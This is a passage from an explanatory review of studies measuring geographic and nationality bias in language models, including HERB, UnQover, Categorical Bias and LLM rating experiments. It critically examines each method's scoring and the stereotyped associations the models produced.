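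| Continent | Countries | BERT | ALBERT | RoBERTa | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 57 | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.070 | 0.012 |
| Asia | 54 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 0.051 | 0.013 |
| Europe | 52 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| North America | 41 | 0.036 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.011 |
| Oceania | 25 | 0.032 | 0.055 | 0.063 | 0.010 |
| South America | 15 | 0.033 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.012 |

BERT's highest continent score is now about 1.3 times its lowest, down from 14 times. No continent leads in all four models, and even the differences within a column are not very reliable. If geonamescache had 14 South American countries instead of 15, for example, all of South America's figures would be 13% lower.

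These averages are lower than the flat scores, by a fifth for BERT and nearly half for BART, so the approximation does not account for everything. The flat scores may be higher because they include cities as well as countries, which would be consistent with treating all regions as one level. City names are often rarer than country names and may give more scattered vectors. Still, the discrepancy is small compared with the fourteenfold difference to be explained.

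South America therefore probably scores highest under HERB, followed by Oceania and North America. They lead because they have the fewest countries in the list. The results are not good evidence that these models judge the people of any one continent less consistently than those of the others.

### What the overall score depends on

The overall score is much higher than any continent's score, which looks odd if one thinks of it as an average. It comes from the same formula one level up. With six continents there are only 15 pairs, so the average distance is divided by 15 instead of by hundreds. Multiplying BERT's overall score of 0.0023223 by 15 gives 0.035, which is about the same as the distances between countries in the table above. (If Antarctica was included there would be 21 pairs and the distance would be 0.049.)

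This distance is measured between the continents' vectors, and about 99% of each vector comes from sentences that name the continent itself, such as "People in Africa are honest." A model's overall HERB score therefore depends almost entirely on 112 sentences about each of six continents, or 672 sentences in all. A strong prejudice about one country would barely change the score. Li and colleagues designed HERB to avoid this problem, which they illustrated with the example of baldness and the United Kingdom.

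The extra division is the same for every model, so it doesn't distort comparisons between them. But these comparisons mainly show how differently each model treats the six continent names. With so few names, quirks of wording can easily affect the results. For example, "North America" and "South America" are the only two-word names, and they share the word "America".

### Removing one topic at a time

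Li and colleagues tested the word list in two ways, using only ALBERT. First, they removed one of the five topics and recomputed the scores. Then they restored the topic but replaced each of its words with a similar one. The table shows the overall score after each change, compared with 3.3045 for the original list.

| Topic | Removed | Change | Replaced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 3.3410 | +1.1% | 3.4786 | +5.3% |
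| Intelligence | 3.2947 | −0.3% | 3.2152 | −2.7% |
| Appearance | 3.3870 | +2.5% | 3.3734 | +2.1% |
| Strength | 2.9390 | −11.1% | 3.2607 | −1.3% |
| Morality | 3.3970 | +2.8% | 3.4558 | +4.6% |

Removing words can raise the score because HERB scales every vector to length one. If the continents differ little on the morality words, removing them gives more weight to words on which the continents differ more. If the score falls, the removed words separated the continents more than the remaining words did.

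Removing either the strength words or the intelligence words lowered ALBERT's score, so Li and colleagues conclude that ALBERT learned more bias from these two topics. The strength result partly supports this, since strength words make up about a fifth of the list and removing them lowered the score by a ninth. The 0.3% fall for intelligence is too small to mean much, and suggests that the intelligence words are about average.

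The result for strength concerns the overall score, which mainly reflects the names of the continents. Removing the strength words had less effect within continents, where scores fell by 6% for Asia, 5% for Europe and 2% for Africa, and rose slightly in the column labelled South America. ALBERT's associations with strength seem to differ more between "Africa" and "Europe" than between, say, Kenya and Ghana, but the test doesn't show which continents it associates with strength.

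Bad grammar might also contribute, since nine of the 23 strength entries don't fit the template. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because none of the occupations fits the template either, and removing the occupations raised the score.

### Replacing the words

For the second test, Li and colleagues replaced each entry with the word whose embedding was most similar. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar embeddings, even if their meanings differ. Some replacements were good, such as "truthful" for "honest" and "courageous" for "brave". Others were opposites. "Tolerant" became "intolerant", "optimistic" became "pessimistic" and "thin" became "thick". Several did not describe people. "Bald" became "eagle", "athletic" became "basketball", "fat" became "calories", "warrior" became "dragon" and "kind" became "sort".

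The overall score changed by at most 5.3%, which Li and colleagues take as proof that HERB is robust. The scores within continents also changed modestly, but all six rose in all five tests. The largest increase was 10%, in the column labelled North America, when the appearance words were replaced.

Changes of roughly this size are likely whatever HERB measures, because about four fifths of the list stayed the same each time. Removing the appearance words changed the overall score by 2.5%, so replacing them was unlikely to change it by much more. Replacing all five topics at once would have been a harder test.

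It is also debatable whether the score's stability across word lists is a good sign. A measure of how differently a model judges people should change little if "truthful" replaces "honest", but it should change more if the list includes words like "bald" or "eagle", since "People in Peru are eagle" expresses no judgement of Peruvians. If a list containing "eagle", "basketball" and "calories" gives nearly the same score as one without them, some of the score probably comes from differences that have little to do with traits, such as how easily the model recovers each place name.

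Removing the strength words lowered the score by 11%, but with the replacements in their place it was only 1.3% below the original. Many of the replacements still concern strength, including "powerful", "weaker" and "victory", so ALBERT may really treat the continents differently on strength. But the list also includes "party", "interaction" and "spiky", and the test can't separate their effect from that of the other words.

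The swapped opposites affect HERB less than one might expect, because sparseness ignores direction. If a model gives Norway a higher score than Peru for "tolerant" and a lower one for "intolerant", the distance between the two countries can be the same in both cases. The HERB score can therefore stay stable even when the traits a model links with a place are completely reversed.

### Training on biased sentences

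A HERB score of 2.3 is hard to interpret by itself, so Li and colleagues trained BERT on sentences they describe as toxic and measured how its score changed.

For each of the 112 descriptive words, the researchers selected the 20 sentences with the highest likelihoods under the usual formula, 2,240 in total. They then masked the place name in each sentence and trained BERT to predict it. For example, the correct answer for "People in ___ are clever" was one of the 20 places that already scored highest for "clever". They trained BERT for 20 epochs, or passes through all the sentences, and computed the HERB scores after each one. The overall score and the continents' scores tended to rise with the number of epochs.

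Li and colleagues conclude that HERB can reflect how much biased text a model has been trained on. The experiment does show that the score rises with further training, as expected. If it had stayed the same or fallen, that would have been a serious problem for HERB.

The increase in the score is weaker evidence that it responds to bias in particular, because there was no control group. Any training on 2,240 sentences of the form "People in ___ are ..." teaches BERT which places to expect in this template. That makes some names easier to recover than others, which can move their descriptive vectors even if the model learns nothing about the people who live there. A suitable control would use the same places and words but pair them at random. If the score rose just as much, stereotypes would not explain the increase.

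Li and colleagues chose the sentences by likelihood, which adds to this concern because likelihood depends partly on how well BERT recovers the place name. A place with an easily recovered name could be among the top 20 for "honest", "treacherous" and most of the other words. Much of the training would then repeat a short list of names.

Calling the sentences "toxic" is also misleading. Each word on the list accounts for 20 of them, so BERT was trained on claims that people in certain places are kind, brilliant or punctual as well as claims that they are ugly or feeble. Most of the sentences were probably compliments, since the list has more favourable words than unfavourable ones.

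## Which countries are linked with bad traits

To find which countries a model links with violence or dishonesty, researchers have to name an unfavourable trait and see which country the model attaches to it, because the distance between two countries' vectors does not show this. In the largest such test, which covered 69 countries, the models attached unfavourable traits mostly to countries outside the West, but these models had been further trained to answer questions. Results for masked language models without this extra training are less consistent, and the country most strongly linked with an unfavourable trait depends on the trait, the wording and the language of the training text.

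### Questions that have no answer

Take the passage "A Libyan man lives in the same city with a French man" and the question "Who was dangerous and looked like a thug?" Nothing in the passage favours either man, so a model that prefers one of them must be relying on something else. Li, Khot and colleagues (2020), in *UNQOVERing Stereotyping Biases via Underspecified Questions*, call such questions underspecified and built a test called UnQover out of them. (Their first author, Tao Li, is not the Li of the HERB paper.)

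Li, Khot and colleagues mainly tested question-answering models, which are masked language models fine-tuned to find the answer to a question in a passage. The model's score for a candidate answer is the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's start and end. They don't rescale the two candidates' scores to add up to one, because rescaling would make a model that gave both men very low scores, such as 0.01 and 0.1, look almost certain about the second.

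These scores are unreliable if taken at face value. The table shows an example from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Passage | Question | Gerald | Jennifer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer. | Who was a hunter? | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Gerald lives in the same city with Jennifer. | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.35 | 0.62 |
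| Jennifer lives in the same city with Gerald. | Who was a hunter? | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Jennifer lives in the same city with Gerald. | Who can never be a hunter? | 0.12 | 0.86 |

RoBERTa picks Jennifer as the likelier hunter in the top row but Gerald when the names are swapped, so the order of the names affects its answer. The top row alone is therefore not enough to show that RoBERTa links hunting with Jennifer. RoBERTa also picks Jennifer in the second row, where the question asks for the opposite, so its answer depends only partly on what the question says about hunting.

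UnQover cancels both errors by combining all four rows. For a person x₁ and a trait a, with ā as the negated trait, it computes

B(x₁) = ½[S₁₂(x₁, a) + S₂₁(x₁, a)] − ½[S₁₂(x₁, ā) + S₂₁(x₁, ā)]

Here S is the model's score and the subscripts give the order of the names. The comparative score is half the difference between the two people:

C(x₁, x₂) = ½[B(x₁) − B(x₂)]

For Gerald, B is ½(0.26 + 0.54) − ½(0.35 + 0.12), or 0.165. For Jennifer it is ½(0.73 + 0.45) − ½(0.62 + 0.86), or −0.15. C is therefore about 0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, a modest preference for Gerald as the hunter. (The paper prints 0.31, which leaves out the last halving, but the sign is the same.)

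If a model favours whichever name comes last, or favours a name regardless of the question, the extra score appears on both sides of each subtraction and cancels out. For countries, this removes much of the advantage that common names have over rare ones, which HERB does not remove.

The method depends on the model understanding "never". If a model ignored the word, both values of B would be zero, and so would C, however prejudiced the model was. Li, Khot and colleagues chose "never" and antonyms because the models handled them better than other negations, but the errors were still large. In their data on gender and occupations, they compared each person's score with the other person's score on the negated question. The two scores should be equal, but the average gap ranged from 0.31 to 0.58 across the SQuAD models. UnQover therefore probably understates the bias of models that handle negation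 badly.

### Sixty-nine countries

The nationality test combines 69 countries, 64 unfavourable attributes and 12 templates into about 1.2 million examples. The attributes come from StereoSet and cover topics such as crime, violence and poverty. Li, Khot and colleagues fine-tuned five models on SQuAD and, separately, on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. The models were the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT.

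A country's score for an attribute is the average of C over all the countries it is paired with. A positive score means that the model tends to choose that country for the bad trait. Averaging these scores over all attributes gives a ranking of countries for each model. Across the five SQuAD models, the rankings clearly separated Western countries, which had lower scores, from non-Western ones.

The table lists the countries in the three strongest pairings of a country and an attribute for the larger models.

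| Model | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | Fine-tuned on NewsQA |
|---|---|---|
| BERT large | Namibia, Guinea, Sri Lanka | Mali, Kosovo, Namibia |
| RoBERTa base | Syria, Yemen, Somalia | Honduras, Dominica, Mozambique |
| RoBERTa large | Libya, Nigeria, Somalia | Somalia, Uzbekistan, Nigeria |

Kosovo is the only European country here. The bad traits include killing for Syria and Yemen, sexist violence for Libya, and a bad reputation for Nigeria. These preferences were also consistent. For example, RoBERTa base chose Syria over the other country for killing in about 99% of comparisons, which gives an average score of 0.98 if choosing Syria counts as +1 and choosing the other country counts as −1.

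The boundary seems more stable than the position of any one country. For RoBERTa base, the two columns share no country, although they differ only in the set of questions used for fine-tuning. Some turnover in the top three is expected with more than 4,000 possible pairings, but it makes "RoBERTa is most prejudiced against Syria" a poor summary.

The boundary calls for caution, partly because the scores are relative. A preference for one country is always an equal preference against another, so some countries must come last if the model distinguishes between them at all. A ranking also hides how small the differences are. DistilBERT's strongest pairing after training on NewsQA scored only 0.07, compared with 0.26 for RoBERTa large.

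The results may also depend on the choice of attributes. Li, Khot and colleagues acknowledge that StereoSet's prejudices may reflect a Western view. For example, "full of savages" is an old Western insult for colonised peoples and would rarely be aimed at a country such as Belgium. A list that included arrogance, greed or invading other countries might have divided the countries differently.

For the bare masked models, the question becomes a gap to fill, as in "John got off the flight to visit Mary. ___ was a senator." The only reported result for nationality bias in these models is its intensity, which is calculated by taking each country's largest score in either direction and averaging the sizes. Intensity measures how strong the preferences are, but not which countries the models disfavour. The test also leaves out countries whose names are not single tokens.

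Fine-tuning considerably changed the strength of the bias. Both RoBERTa models became more biased about nationality, DistilBERT became much less biased, and models fine-tuned on NewsQA were less biased than those fine-tuned on SQuAD. The divide between Western and non-Western countries is therefore a finding about question-answering models. It may well exist in the models before fine-tuning too, but UnQover's published results don't establish that.

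### Popular stereotypes in the bare models

Choenni, Shutova and van Rooij (2021), in *Stepmothers are mean and academics are pretentious*, tested bare models. They typed unfinished questions such as "Why is Norway so" into Google, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and recorded the suggested endings, which for Norway were "healthy", "wealthy", "happy" and "rich". Search engines base these suggestions on what people often type, so the endings are a rough record of popular stereotypes. They collected 396 entries about countries.

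They then gave the same questions, with a blank at the end, to BERT, RoBERTa, BART and two multilingual models. They took each model's 200 most likely words and re-ranked them by how much the country's name raised each word's probability, using Kurita and colleagues' correction. Most of the models recovered stereotypes about countries better than those about any of the other seven kinds of social group in the collection.

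To see whether the associations were good or bad, Choenni and colleagues looked up the predicted words in a dictionary that lists the emotions each word expresses. In RoBERTa base, the words for Greece and Puerto Rico stood out for expressing fear and sadness. Those for Greece included "failing", "crumbling" and "stagnant", and those for Puerto Rico included "turbulent", "battered" and "precarious". They read like news coverage of a debt crisis and a hurricane. They also describe the places rather than the people, so RoBERTa could produce them without associating the people with any personal failing.

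The emotions also varied widely between models. Across all social groups, the two most similar models, RoBERTa base and BART base, had a correlation of 0.44. The base and large versions of the same model showed little or no correlation, even though they had learned from the same text. This can still be consistent with UnQover, where all five models showed the same boundary. A division between two large groups of countries, averaged over 64 attributes, can persist while the finer pattern changes from model to model.

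In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) also found uneven patterns in text-generating models. When told to play people of different nationalities, the models assigned shame, fear and joy disproportionately to some regions.

### The Categorical Bias score

Ahn and Oh's Categorical Bias score is the variance across countries of the association score described earlier (written here as log P′), averaged over templates and attributes:

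CB = (1/|T|)(1/|A|) Σₜ Σₐ Varₙ(log P′)

T is the set of templates, A is the set of attributes, and n indexes the countries. In the earlier invented example, "sailors" had an association of −0.69 with France and +1.39 with Malta, which gives a variance of 1.08. The variance would be the same if the two countries exchanged values, so this score, like HERB's, doesn't show which country is more strongly associated with an attribute. If an attribute changed every country's probability by the same factor, the variance would be zero.

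Ahn and Oh used 30 countries and 70 attributes, most of which are occupations such as "dentist" and "bus driver". About ten are clearly unfavourable, including "assassin", "smuggler" and "war criminal". They computed the score for six versions of BERT, each trained on one language:

| English | German | Turkish | Spanish | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 5.84 | 8.36 | 12.37 | 15.29 | 65.41 |

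Taking the square root and undoing the logarithm makes these numbers easier to interpret. An attribute typically shifts a country's probability, relative to the average country, by a factor of about 2.5 in English, about 50 in Korean, and more than 3,000 in Chinese. Prejudice about dentists and bus drivers seems unlikely to be that strong.

The country names themselves are a more likely cause. As a check, Ahn and Oh took models that had received some further training and added five attributes ("terrorist", "homeless", "evil", "slave" and "idiot") and, separately, five countries (North Korea, Pakistan, Romania, Switzerland and Morocco). In Spanish, the new attributes lowered the score slightly, from 10.60 to 10.27, which implies that these five words separated the countries only about half as much as the original 70. The new countries tripled the score, to 33.21. If the score measured prejudice,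 adding words like "terrorist" should affect it more than adding countries like Switzerland. Comparing scores across languages is therefore risky, and the low English score is weak evidence that English BERT is the least prejudiced of the six.

### Enemies and pirates

The individual completions are more informative because they show which countries a model associates with an attribute. The table lists the three countries most strongly associated with each of two attributes. Ahn and Oh scaled the values to add up to one across the 30 countries, so each country would have 0.033 if the attribute made no difference.

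| Language | "A person from ___ is an enemy." | "People who came from ___ are pirates." |
|---|---|---|
| English | America 0.09, Iraq 0.08, Syria 0.07 | Somalia 0.16, China 0.09, Cuba 0.08 |
| German | America 0.09, Vietnam 0.08, Iraq 0.07 | Somalia 0.11, India 0.06, Cuba 0.06 |
| Korean | Japan 0.31, Israel 0.13, Vietnam 0.11 | Somalia 0.41, Afghanistan 0.08, Cuba 0.07 |

Japan's value for "enemy" in Korean is nine times an equal share, which Ahn and Oh attribute to the Japanese occupation of Korea. The Turkish model ranks China first for "enemy", and the Chinese model ranks Turkey first. It makes sense that results for "enemy" vary more with the language than those for "pirate", since who counts as an enemy depends on who is writing. Somalia ranks first for "pirate" in four of the six languages, presumably because piracy off its coast was news everywhere.

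America's first place in English is harder to explain by hostility. English texts about enemies may often be about America's wars, so the model may have learned that "America" and "enemy" occur together without learning who is whose enemy. America's lead over Iraq is also very small.

Ahn and Oh compared the languages over all the attributes by measuring the distance between each pair's distributions over countries, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. English was 0.16 from German, 0.38 from Korean, and 0.53 from Chinese. Chinese was about equally far from all the other languages, including Korean. This may again have more to do with how the model handles the names than with culture.

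In the same test, multilingual BERT, a single model trained on text in about a hundred languages, gave answers in English and Korean that were 0.37 apart, almost as far apart as those of the two separate models. Even within one model, then, the associations with countries depend on the language of the question, and so probably on what people have written in that language.

Language is only a rough guide to culture, as Ahn and Oh point out, since people in the United States, Britain and India all write in English. Still, there is some evidence from classifiers that the two are linked. In *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, Levy, John and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two multilingual models to judge whether a text is positive or negative, and tested them on 17 nationalities in five languages. The models tended to favour the nationalities dominant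 in each language's culture.

### Greek, Persian and the choice of words

In *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages*, BehnamGhader and Milios (2022) compared three BERT models, one each trained on English, Greek and Persian. They inserted different groups into the same sentence, computed each version's pseudo-likelihood, and scaled the results to add up to one. For "All ___ are prejudiced", Americans scored highest in English (0.94) and Persian (0.50), while Africans scored highest in Greek (0.86). Chinese people were second in Persian, with 0.28.

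The English result is the least persuasive of these because pseudo-likelihood does not correct for how common a name is, and "Americans" is a very common word in English.

The Persian result depends on the wording, since "Americans" attracted unfavourable adjectives but "people from the United States" did not. BehnamGhader and Milios suggest that Iranian media often use "Americans" to mean the American government. By contrast, "people from Israel" drew more hostility than "Israelis". HERB uses only "People in [region]", and Ahn and Oh's templates all use "from", so neither test would detect a prejudice attached to the name of a people.

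BehnamGhader and Milios also tried more than 100 groups and listed the top five for several sentences. For "Why are people from ___ always so prejudiced?", the Greek model gave 0.88 to North Macedonia and 0.06 to Albania, both neighbours of Greece. For "Why are ___ always so prejudiced?", the English model's top five included Sri Lankans, New Zealanders, Swedes and Mauritians. They conclude that the models are highly biased against African, Asian and Middle Eastern countries, but this English list hardly supports that conclusion. Their appendix says the lists come from a score that divides by the name's prior probability. They abandoned that score because tiny priors made rare names dominate, which would explain why Mauritians appear better than a stereotype would.

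The English and Greek models associated Ukrainians with violence, probably because of news about the fighting in Ukraine. As BehnamGhader and Milios observe, such an association doesn't distinguish victims from perpetrators. Ahn and Oh's and UnQover's results for Iraq, Syria and Yemen may not distinguish them either. UnQover's questions ask who committed the act, but a model may still answer with whichever country appeared more often near words for killing in its training data.

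### East and West in Europe

A similar boundary runs through Europe. In *Is a Prestigious Job the same as a Prestigious Country?*, Libovický (2023) studied sentence-embedding models, which represent a whole sentence as one vector and give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. He put the names of 40 European countries into sentences such as "They come from [country]" in 13 languages and averaged each country's vectors. He then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the countries differed most.

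This direction separated Eastern from Western Europe in all 13 languages for three of the four models, and in 11 languages for the fourth. It also correlated with GDP. Libovický repeated the analysis with sentences about prestige, such as "Being from [country] is considered prestigious", and then with sentences about the prestige of jobs. The table shows the correlation with GDP in each case.

| Model | Country of origin | Country prestige | Job prestige, applied to countries |
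|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual MPNet | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Distilled mUSE | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| LaBSE | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| XLM-R, fine-tuned on inference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The first two columns don't show that the models rank countries by prestige, although Libovický describes the main direction as a presumed country prestige. Principal component analysis finds a line, and nothing in the method makes one end better than the other. Mentioning prestige also barely changed the correlations. The simplest explanation is that the models encode which countries are in the East and which are rich, and that this information appears regardless of the sentence's content.

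The last column is a better test because it uses a scale of job prestige, so we know which end is good. The direction that Libovický extracted from the job sentences separated prestigious jobs, such as surgeon, from low-status ones, such as dishwasher, with 85% to 93% accuracy. When he placed the countries on this scale, their order was close to random in three models. Only Distilled mUSE, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, tended to put richer countries nearer the prestigious end. Most of these models can therefore distinguish rich countries from poor ones without associating people from poor countries with low status.

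### Where the tests agree, and why HERB differs

The tests' results are most consistent for the Middle East. The question-answering models link Syria and Yemen with killing, and in English BERT, Iraq and Syria rank just behind America for "enemy". African countries rank poorly in UnQover, but Ahn and Oh's list of 30 countries includes only two from Africa, Egypt and Somalia, so their test offers little evidence for or against this. America is strongly linked with "enemy" in English and German and with "prejudiced" in English and Persian. Question-answering models thus generally link non-Western countries most strongly with traits such as crime and violence, but this pattern does not hold for every model and every bad trait.

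HERB ranks North America first, but this does not contradict these results. Even if its arithmetic and labelling were correct, HERB would measure how much a model distinguishes between a continent's countries, whereas UnQover shows which countries the model chooses for a bad trait. HERB's word list would also miss many of the prejudices about violence and crime that UnQover's list covers.

Newer work has the same difficulty, though some papers are more explicit about it. Sun (2026), in *From Language to Country to Valence*, asked six text-generating models to choose between a stereotypical and a counter-stereotypical completion, ten times for each item. A model scores one whether it always chooses the stereotype or never does. Sun states that the score measures how concentrated the choices are, not which completion the model favors.

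The HERB paper also tests which regions a model links with hate speech, and its result is closer to UnQover's. When Li and colleagues added a sentence about the speaker's origin to posts, a hate-speech detector gave higher probabilities of hate for speakers from African countries than for those from European ones.

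## Asking a model directly to rate people by where they live

Researchers can ask a generative model, such as those behind ChatGPT, how intelligent the residents of a place are or which of two places has smarter people, rather than infer associations from likelihoods. The answers depend both on what the model learned from text and on later training meant to make it helpful and inoffensive. In most of these tests, models rate people from richer places higher on ability. Results for other traits vary more, and some of the tests make weak preferences look strong.

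### Two thousand places and five traits

*Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (Manvi, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of 2,000 inhabited places around the world. The prompt asked for a rating from 0.0 to 9.9, relative to all other populated places on Earth, and specified the exact answer format, partly to avoid refusals.

The researchers first asked about facts such as temperature and population density. The models ranked places quite accurately, and the Spearman correlation between their rankings and real data reached 0.89. (A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.) The researchers then asked about five traits of the residents. They argue that an unbiased model would give every place the same rating, answer at random or decline. The table shows how the ratings correlated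 with infant survival, used here as a proxy for living conditions.

| Trait | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini Pro | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Attractiveness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Morality | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Intelligence | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
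| Work ethic | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.66 |

All the correlations were positive. The lowest ratings were mostly in Africa, South Asia and parts of the Middle East, and the highest in North America, Europe, Australia and parts of East Asia. As a control, Manvi and colleagues asked about quantities that hardly depend on location, such as average body temperature. The models agreed little on these, so they weren't just giving rich places higher numbers on every question.

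The last column shows differences between places that don't appear in GPT-4 Turbo's stated ratings. The model gave nearly the same morality rating everywhere, but the probabilities of the possible ratings still varied. Two towns might both get a 5, for example, with a 6 slightly more probable for one of them. When Manvi and colleagues averaged the possible first digits, weighted by their probabilities, the correlation for morality rose from 0.10 to 0.55.

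Their bias score combines three quantities:

B = ρ · MAD · a²

Here ρ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answered. Averaged over the five traits, the score was 0.54 for Gemini Pro, 0.32 for Mixtral, 0.19 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.10 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.09 for Llama 2. For morality, Gemini Pro had a score of 0.77 and a correlation of 0.63, so its ratings were on average at least 1.2 points (0.77/0.63) from their mean, which is a lot on a ten-point scale.

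Squaring the answer rate heavily rewards refusals. If a model declines half the questions, its score falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, even if its remaining answers are just as prejudiced.

### The same questions in 2026

These five models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones show the same pattern. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (*Seeing Is Locating*, 2026) put the five trait questions to six "decision models", which return a probability for each label on a list instead of writing text. Companies use these models to classify and grade, much as they use fine-tuned encoders. Wongso and colleagues used the 100 possible ratings as labels and averaged them, weighting each by its probability.

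All six models gave lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, on all five traits. For intelligence, the size of the bias score was 0.84 for KnowLine, 0.68 for Sieve, 0.64 for Jev, 0.51 for pplx-decider, 0.45 for GLiDE and 0.05 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The first three exceed Gemini Pro's 0.54 in the earlier study, but the comparison is rough because the earlier scores used each model's single most probable rating.

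The pattern persisted when the prompt contained only coordinates, where a model can't be reacting directly to how common a place's name is or how many tokens it has. The models could also rank places by infant mortality fairly well from coordinates alone, so they evidently had enough information to tell poor regions from rich ones.

GPT-6 Luna's low score is misleading. It rated almost every place about 5.0 for intelligence, so its MAD is tiny, and it refused 8.8% of the questions. But the small differences between places still correlated with infant mortality. Wongso and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with the correlation.

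The researchers also tested the two general models that the open decision models were built from. Qwen scored 0.50 for intelligence, close to its two descendants' scores of 0.51 and 0.45. Gemma scored 0.73, between its descendants' scores of 0.84 and 0.68. The researchers conclude that the decision models inherited most of their bias. But the Gemma model had already gone through instruction training, which uses examples to teach a model to follow requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the bias came from pre-training.

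### Warmth and competence in China

The link between wealth and perceived ability also appears within a single country. In *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, Di, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked three Chinese and three American models to rate residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions from 1 to 5 on eight traits. Four traits concerned warmth, such as friendliness and trustworthiness, and four concerned competence, such as intelligence and ambition. Social psychologists use these two dimensions because many human stereotypes are favourable on one and unfavourable on the other.

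The models' stereotypes were mixed in the same way. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, rated Shanghai 5.0 for capability but 2.1 for friendliness, and Tibet 2.7 for capability but 4.7 for friendliness. Warmth and competence were negatively correlated in all six models, though only weakly in GPT-5.4. Averaged over the models, the correlation with regional GDP was 0.81 for competence and −0.33 for warmth.

Worldwide, by contrast, ratings of likability and morality also rose with living standards. Testing only for intelligence would reveal a prejudice against poorer provinces but miss the positive traits that are also part of the stereotype.

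The correlation of 0.81 probably overstates the role of wealth, because Di and colleagues used each region's total GDP, which depends on population as well as prosperity. With disposable income per person, the correlation falls to 0.68, which is still substantial. The models' competence rankings were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.88 between models. Switching the prompts from Chinese to English changed the rankings only modestly.

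### What a forced choice measures

Di and colleagues also made the models choose between two people who differed only in where they came from, in nine tasks that included picking a student for an exchange programme, a romantic partner and someone to trust with an important matter. Each model compared every pair of regions in both orders, and a region's score was the share of comparisons it won. The table averages the reported standard deviations across the eight traits and across the nine tasks.

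| Model | Spread of ratings (1 to 5) | Spread of choice scores (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.43 | 0.28 |

Claude Sonnet 5 has the most even ratings but ties for the most uneven choices, while GLM-5.2 is the reverse. This can happen because the forced-choice results in the second column mainly measure how consistent a model's preferences are, not how strong they are. If a model always follows one fixed ranking of the 34 regions, the top region wins every comparison, the bottom region wins none and the rest are evenly spaced in between. The standard deviation is then 0.30, the highest possible value, whether the model strongly prefers Beijing to Gansu or would barely distinguish them on a scale.

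Consistent weak preferences can still do harm. If an employer used such a model to break ties between equal candidates, those from the same provinces would lose every time. But three of the nine tasks only require the model to pick who is "more likely to work as" something, such as a cleaner, nurse or lawyer. Those answers are guesses about occupations, and being picked as the likelier cleaner is hardly a sign of favour.

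*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) scores models differently, by the share of their answers that name a region, multiplied by ten. It asked ten models 100 questions, such as whether to interview a candidate from India or one from the UK, and often demanded a one-word answer. GPT-3.5 scored highest with 9.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowest with 2.5. A model that always chose the Indian candidate would score the same as one that always chose the British candidate or one that chose at random, so the results mostly show how often each model declined to choose. They are also old, since the tests took place between July and September 2024 and some of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, were already dated by then. Each model answered each question only once.

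*The silicon gaze* (Kerche, Zook and Graham, 2026), a much larger study, does record which place wins. In spring 2025, the researchers sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", and they told the model it had to pick one. They asked about each pair in both orders. A country gained a point if it won both times and lost one if it lost both times, so a model that always picked the first name would produce only ties.

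When asked where people are "smarter", the model ranked all the high-income countries in the top group and most African countries in the bottom group, with Chad last. Within Brazil, it ranked São Paulo near the top and the northern states of Amazonas and Maranhão far below. Other questions produced different patterns. Iran ranked first for poetry, and Brazil and Nigeria both ranked high for music.

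About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. This happened most often when the question was about stupidity, ugliness or laziness, and least often when it was about topics such as safety or political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback, in which people reward polite and harmless answers, influenced this pattern, but they couldn't check because they had no access to the model's training.

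For the AlgorithmWatch article *Never tell an AI you're from Naples*, journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) asked four open models in which of two European cities people were more intelligent. Stockholm and Vienna ranked at or near the top in all four, and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. Mistral and Lucie, both French, did not favour Paris. Kayser-Bril borrowed his method from a peer-reviewed paper that he doesn't name in the text, almost certainly *The silicon gaze*, since the scoring rule is the same.

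He then added two checks that undermine part of the result. When he asked for the most stupid cities, only Google's Gemma 3 tended to reverse its ranking. Lucie and the Polish model PLLuM put Vienna or Stockholm first in almost any category. All four models also produced a ranking for "applestogliggogistest", a word he had made up. For Lucie and PLLuM, at least, the intelligence ranking may reflect a general tendency to rank certain city names first. UnQover's negated questions would cancel much of this effect.

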